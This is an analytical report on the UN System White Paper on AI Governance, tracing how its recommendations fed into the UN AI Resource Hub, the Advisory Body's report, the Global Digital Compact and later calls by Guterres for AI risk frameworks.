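Technical rules on AI would need frequent updates. Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 computing operations in training as an example of a licensing threshold, but noted that the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. If regulators took ICAO's usual two years to change it, developers could meanwhile build more capable models below the threshold. It would be better to agree on the threshold's purpose in a treaty and let a technical committee revise the number.

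### Working with companies

The working group wanted companies involved in AI governance because they do most AI development, but it didn't want them to control the rules. The WHO has a procedure for this, which it used to write its regulatory guidance on AI for health. Companies give technical advice through advisory boards, and a group of experts then filters it. Member states also comment, and they make the final decision without companies taking part.

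The ITU gives companies a larger role than the WHO does, letting them join as members and help decide on technical standards, mostly by consensus. This is reasonable for standards that let different manufacturers' equipment work together, since the manufacturers know what is feasible and will have to use the standards. The WHO's approach is safer for rules that would cost companies money or delay their products. The working group praised both approaches without saying which kinds of AI rules each would suit.

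Governments can still depend on companies that have no vote. Trager and colleagues observed that a small number of private organizations had most of the expertise needed to write standards for advanced AI. If officials cannot check what those organizations tell them, the companies can shape a rule before anyone votes on it. The working group's recommendation that the UN hire more AI specialists of its own is therefore at least as important as the voting rules, though the group acknowledged that the UN would have to compete with the AI industry for them.

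The UN System White Paper on AI Governance found that companies' reports on AI safety were voluntary and had no standard measures, which makes it hard to compare companies. It suggested discussing standardized disclosures across the life of an AI system, with lighter demands on small companies. Investors could use the same information to decide where to invest.

### Preparing for risks that have not yet appeared

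Anticipatory governance means planning for a problem before it arrives and agreeing on which signs should trigger action. The World Food Programme's work on food crises is the most practical example. The Programme found that agencies had no uniform way to judge whether acting early had worked, so it helped develop common principles that included shared indicators and projections. Successful schemes also settle in advance who will act and where the money will come from.

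For AI, the working group wanted governments and others to agree on what they were trying to protect, such as safety and well-being, before building forecasts. It expected global agreement to be difficult and again recommended working by sector or region. This approach could help with a risk such as job losses in one industry, but it is less suitable for a model that could harm many sectors and countries at once, where an early warning would matter most.

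The white paper says very little about the most extreme risks. Its summary opens by mentioning world leaders' concerns about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), but its chapter on institutions has only one sentence on the UN's role in dealing with these risks and with complex AI-driven attacks on states. There, the paper calls for "further deliberations". It is even more tentative in its recommendations, which propose deliberation on whether the UN can play a role at all.

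This gap exists partly because the working group asked agencies what they already did, and no agency had the job of preventing an AI catastrophe. In 2023, the UN's High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism suggested a fund for research and preparedness on existential risks from ungoverned AI. The working group cited a study by Fournier-Tombs and colleagues that quoted this recommendation, but it did not discuss the fund. It could have done so without settling how likely an AI catastrophe is, since governments routinely prepare for disasters they consider improbable.

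## What the paper recommended and what followed

The working group made six general recommendations to the UN system and the Advisory Body. AI governance within the UN should rest on international law, with separate guidance for sectors that need it. It should draw on the UN's existing rules, expertise and ability to bring people together. Incentives and safeguards should suit the type of AI system. Governance should include functions such as research, standard-setting and monitoring. New efforts should build on what agencies already do, partly because treaties take a long time to make. Work on AI should also connect with work on data governance, since AI depends on good data.

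Most of the paper's recommendations are too broad to tell whether the UN has carried them out. The advice to build on existing agencies mattered most, because governments and UN officials were already arguing about whether to create new institutions for AI.

### The nine specific recommendations

The other nine recommendations were addressed only to the UN system and are concrete enough to compare with later records. The main records are two UN Chief Executives Board documents, *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024) and *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025). ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) covers that agency's own AI work. The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which supplies technology to UN organizations, announced services in *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub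 to Accelerate AI Deployment* (2025).

In the table, "unclear" means that the later work fits the recommendation but these records do not connect it to the white paper.

| What the paper asked for | What happened later | Link to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| A combined "toolbox" of UN instruments relevant to AI | The working group launched the UN AI Resource Hub in December 2025 | Clear: the toolbox was in the group's 2024 plan |
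| Taxonomies that sort the principles and rules in existing instruments | The hub sorts UN activities into standard categories; HLCP's 2025 record mentions no taxonomy of legal rules | Partial: taxonomies were in the 2024 plan |
| Internal policies on the UN's own use of AI | An HLCM task force worked on a model policy; ITU wrote guidelines for its staff on generative AI | Weak: the task force was already at work |
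| Stronger, linked observatories that share good practice | ITU surveyed its member states' AI policies in 2025, as it had in 2023 | Unclear |
| Use of existing expert networks to build scientific consensus | The General Assembly created a new scientific panel in 2025 | Weak: the Advisory Body had proposed a panel |
| More AI expertise inside the UN | UNICC announced an academy to train UN staff | Unclear, though the 2024 plan included in-house expertise |
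| Sandboxes (controlled settings) for developing shared ways to assess AI risks | UNICC announced a sandbox for trying out AI tools within the UN, which is a different purpose | Unclear |
| Foresight in all UN work on AI, and discussion of whether the UN has a role on existential risks | ITU ran a foresight class for regulators; HLCP's AI discussions in October 2024 and October 2025 record nothing on existential risks | Partial: foresight was in the 2024 plan |
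| Investment in talent, data, computing power and regulators' skills | ITU workshops in four Asian countries trained 253 people from 16 states in 2025 | Unclear |

Only the toolbox can be traced from recommendation to finished product. Agencies might well have done much of the rest without the white paper. The ITU, for example, was training officials long before it came out.

### From the toolbox to the AI Resource Hub

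HLCP approved the draft in March 2024 and asked the working group to propose ways to improve coordination on AI governance, taking the paper's recommendations into account. That October in Madrid, Lamanauskas and Ramos presented a 12-month plan that included the toolbox, the taxonomies and stronger in-house skills in AI and foresight.

Most members supported the work on a toolbox, taxonomies and sandboxes but asked for details. They also wanted a shorter list of activities that the group could finish within a year. They preferred to leave operational work and direct dealings with governments to other forums. They were wary of duplicating the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, which member states had adopted two weeks earlier.

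Members also suggested ethical guidelines for humanitarian work and better alignment of the agencies' AI readiness assessments (UNESCO and UNDP each had one). HLCP extended the working group by 12 months and sent the plan back for revision. It approved a new version in March 2025.

The main result was the AI Resource Hub, a searchable public website. In October 2025 the working group reported that the hub covered more than 700 initiatives from over 50 UN entities. By its launch on 15 December, the number of initiatives had passed 750, according to ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub*.

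The UN AI Resource Hub provides only a small part of the toolbox that the working group had described. The toolbox was supposed to present legal, policy and technical instruments systematically, so that governments could understand and adopt them and monitor the results. The hub is mainly a catalogue of projects. Its home page offers "All UN AI Activities", and one entry is an ITU project to improve skills in AI and machine learning. The hub also includes some policies on responsible AI.

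A labour ministry that wanted to know how international law limits automated hiring would need the relevant treaties, a list of the countries they bind and some guidance on applying them to software. A catalogue of projects could help the ministry find an agency to ask, but the ministry would still have to get the legal answer from that agency.

Much of the hub's content also predates it, because the hub draws on the ITU's annual report on the UN's AI activities, which counted 406 projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024. The working group added a search function and standard categories, and agencies can update their own entries. These features should help agencies avoid duplicating each other's projects, which was one of the hub's aims. Building the hub did not require the harder work of deciding which laws apply to AI and how.

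The ITU and three other standards organizations have listed more than 700 AI standards and technical publications in another database. This one is closer to one part of the toolbox because it lists actual instruments, though only technical ones. The ITU calls it an "AI standards exchange", a name the Advisory Body had used for one of its own proposals in 2024, so the idea probably came from there and not from the white paper.

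### Rules for the UN's own use of AI

The Copenhagen session that commissioned the white paper also led to the HLCM task force on the UN's own use of AI. When the working group recommended internal policies, it was supporting work the task force had already begun on a framework for a model policy, which organizations could adapt when writing their own rules.

The task force also produced the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), which deals with practice more than rules. It maps AI projects across the system and warns that agencies working separately may duplicate each other's efforts and miss the chance to negotiate jointly with suppliers. It also collects tools, including a questionnaire for deciding which uses of AI to pursue first and the World Intellectual Property Organization's method for assessing the risks of commercial AI products.

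An agency's technology department would probably find these tools more useful than another set of principles. They are of limited help to a government that wants to regulate AI companies, because they cover how the UN itself buys and builds AI.

### What became of the working group

HLCP ended the working group's mandate in October 2025 because the committee's subsidiary groups are temporary and exist for internal coordination, not because of any judgment on the hub. HLCP's chair had told members at the previous session that the group would not continue beyond October, following guidance from Guterres, the chair of the CEB. Members strongly supported a proposal from the ITU and UNESCO to turn the group into a stand-alone body.

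By December 2025, the inter-agency working group had become what the ITU called a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with the ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* puts its membership at over 50 entities. The outcome document of the UN's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society called on the group to map the UN's AI training programmes, and the results appear on the UN AI Resource Hub.

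UN organizations set up a Working Group on Digital Technologies to follow up the Global Digital Compact, and its AI subgroup now works alongside the older working group. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lead the subgroup. The two groups hold regular joint meetings, which is sensible, but it is unclear whether the UN needs both.

### How the Advisory Body used the paper

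Ramos told HLCP in October 2024 that the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), contained "rich references" to UN instruments, based on the white paper's analysis. The report supports her on this narrow point. It includes a full-page chart of UN documents relevant to AI and credits it to the white paper's draft of 28 February 2024. A long footnote describes the survey but dates it to February 2024, about four months after it began.

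The Advisory Body counted 27 instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents specifically on AI, none binding. These totals differ from those in the official annex, but the pattern is the same.

The Advisory Body was more critical of the instruments than the working group, which had thought they provided "a strong foundation". The Advisory Body saw them as ad hoc responses that had developed "without an overarching strategy", which invited overlaps and reduced their impact. It pointed out that no UN entity dealt with AI governance comprehensively. Each entity also tended to work with one kind of ministry, such as telecommunications ministries for the ITU and labour ministries for the ILO.

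These views are compatible, and the Advisory Body agreed that the agencies' efforts could be valuable "with proper orchestration". But it wanted a new AI office under the Secretary-General to do the orchestrating. Its other six proposals were:

- an independent scientific panel;
- a policy dialogue twice a year;
- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network of training centres;
- a global fund;
- a framework for the data used to train AI.

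It is hard to trace any of the Advisory Body's seven proposals to the white paper, because the body also drew on more than 250 written submissions and 18 expert consultations with over 500 participants. The paper's clearest contribution was the inventory, which the Advisory Body used as evidence that the UN system needed better coordination.

The white paper's working group and the Advisory Body agreed that the UN should not set up a powerful AI agency yet. The Advisory Body found that nobody had made the case for one that could monitor AI and enforce rules, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. Unlike the working group, it described what might change the answer, including the prospect of AI systems that people could not control and signs of "superintelligence". This is more useful than the white paper's call for further deliberation because it gives governments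 something specific to watch for. The Advisory Body also acknowledged that if governments wait for the threat to appear, their response may come too late.

### The dispute over new institutions

The white paper appeared during a political argument about the UN's role in AI governance. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) described a confidential paper that the United States had circulated to other governments. The US considered proposals for new UN panels, funds or other mechanisms on AI "premature". It first wanted a clearer understanding of what existing agencies could not do.

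The US argued that existing UN agencies could consider AI within their own fields. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could consider its uses in food security, and the World Meteorological Organization could consider its effect on forecasting. The US said a scientific panel might fail to reach consensus on technical questions, and a new forum could duplicate existing ones such as the Internet Governance Forum. It also did not accept that the UN should be at the centre of international work on AI. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for this work, with governments in charge.

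The US and the working group both favoured existing agencies, but the US wanted to limit the UN's role, while the working group wanted governments to make more use of the UN. Nothing in Lynch's account suggests that either paper influenced the other.

The UN was also divided internally. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was promoting a central role for the UN in AI governance. Diplomats told Lynch that agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO objected because they were already doing what he proposed. Those two agencies led the working group, so the white paper's main conclusion supported their side.

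The US had asked a reasonable question about gaps, but the white paper was poorly suited to answering it because its survey covered only what agencies already did. The Advisory Body gave a more convincing answer: no agency had the job of assessing the technology as a whole, and better coordination among specialists would not necessarily produce such an assessment.

### The Global Digital Compact, the panel and the dialogue

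Governments eventually agreed to new bodies, though more modest ones than the Advisory Body had in mind. The proposed AI fund shrank under pressure during the negotiations. According to Lynch, the Advisory Body suggested in March 2024 starting with $10 billion, but an early draft of the Compact set a target of $100 million. The Advisory Body's final report estimated that $350 million to $1 billion a year was needed.

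Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. It covered AI and proposed an office to coordinate digital work across the UN system. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Advisory Body had recommended a panel and a dialogue, so its report is a much more likely source for them than the white paper, which had proposed strengthening existing expert networks.

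In the resolution, governments also asked the Secretary-General to arrange support for the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on UN organizations, including the working group, which they named. This was a compromise between the two sides of the dispute, since governments created new forums but relied on existing agencies to help run them. The agencies must provide the staff and money from what they already have.

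The ITU expected the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, alongside its annual AI for Good summit. That November, Guterres told the Security Council that the dialogue gave every country a voice and that the panel gave them all the same evidence. "We must use them to build effective cooperation," he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

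He wanted that agreement to include common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks. He also wanted to hold the companies that build these systems accountable, as governments had done with the makers of aircraft and nuclear technology. The white paper had also drawn on aviation and nuclear energy, but so had many other proposals, so the similarity is not evidence that he took the comparison from the paper.

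On 23 November, the day before that speech, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

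These reports do not connect the call to the white paper, and the call goes further than the working group did. The group saw a case for minimum safety standards, but its final recommendations went no further than sandboxes where experts could develop ways of assessing risk. A year is also very little time, given that member states took about 11 months after adopting the Compact to settle how the panel and the dialogue would work, even though this did not require any government or company to accept limits on AI.
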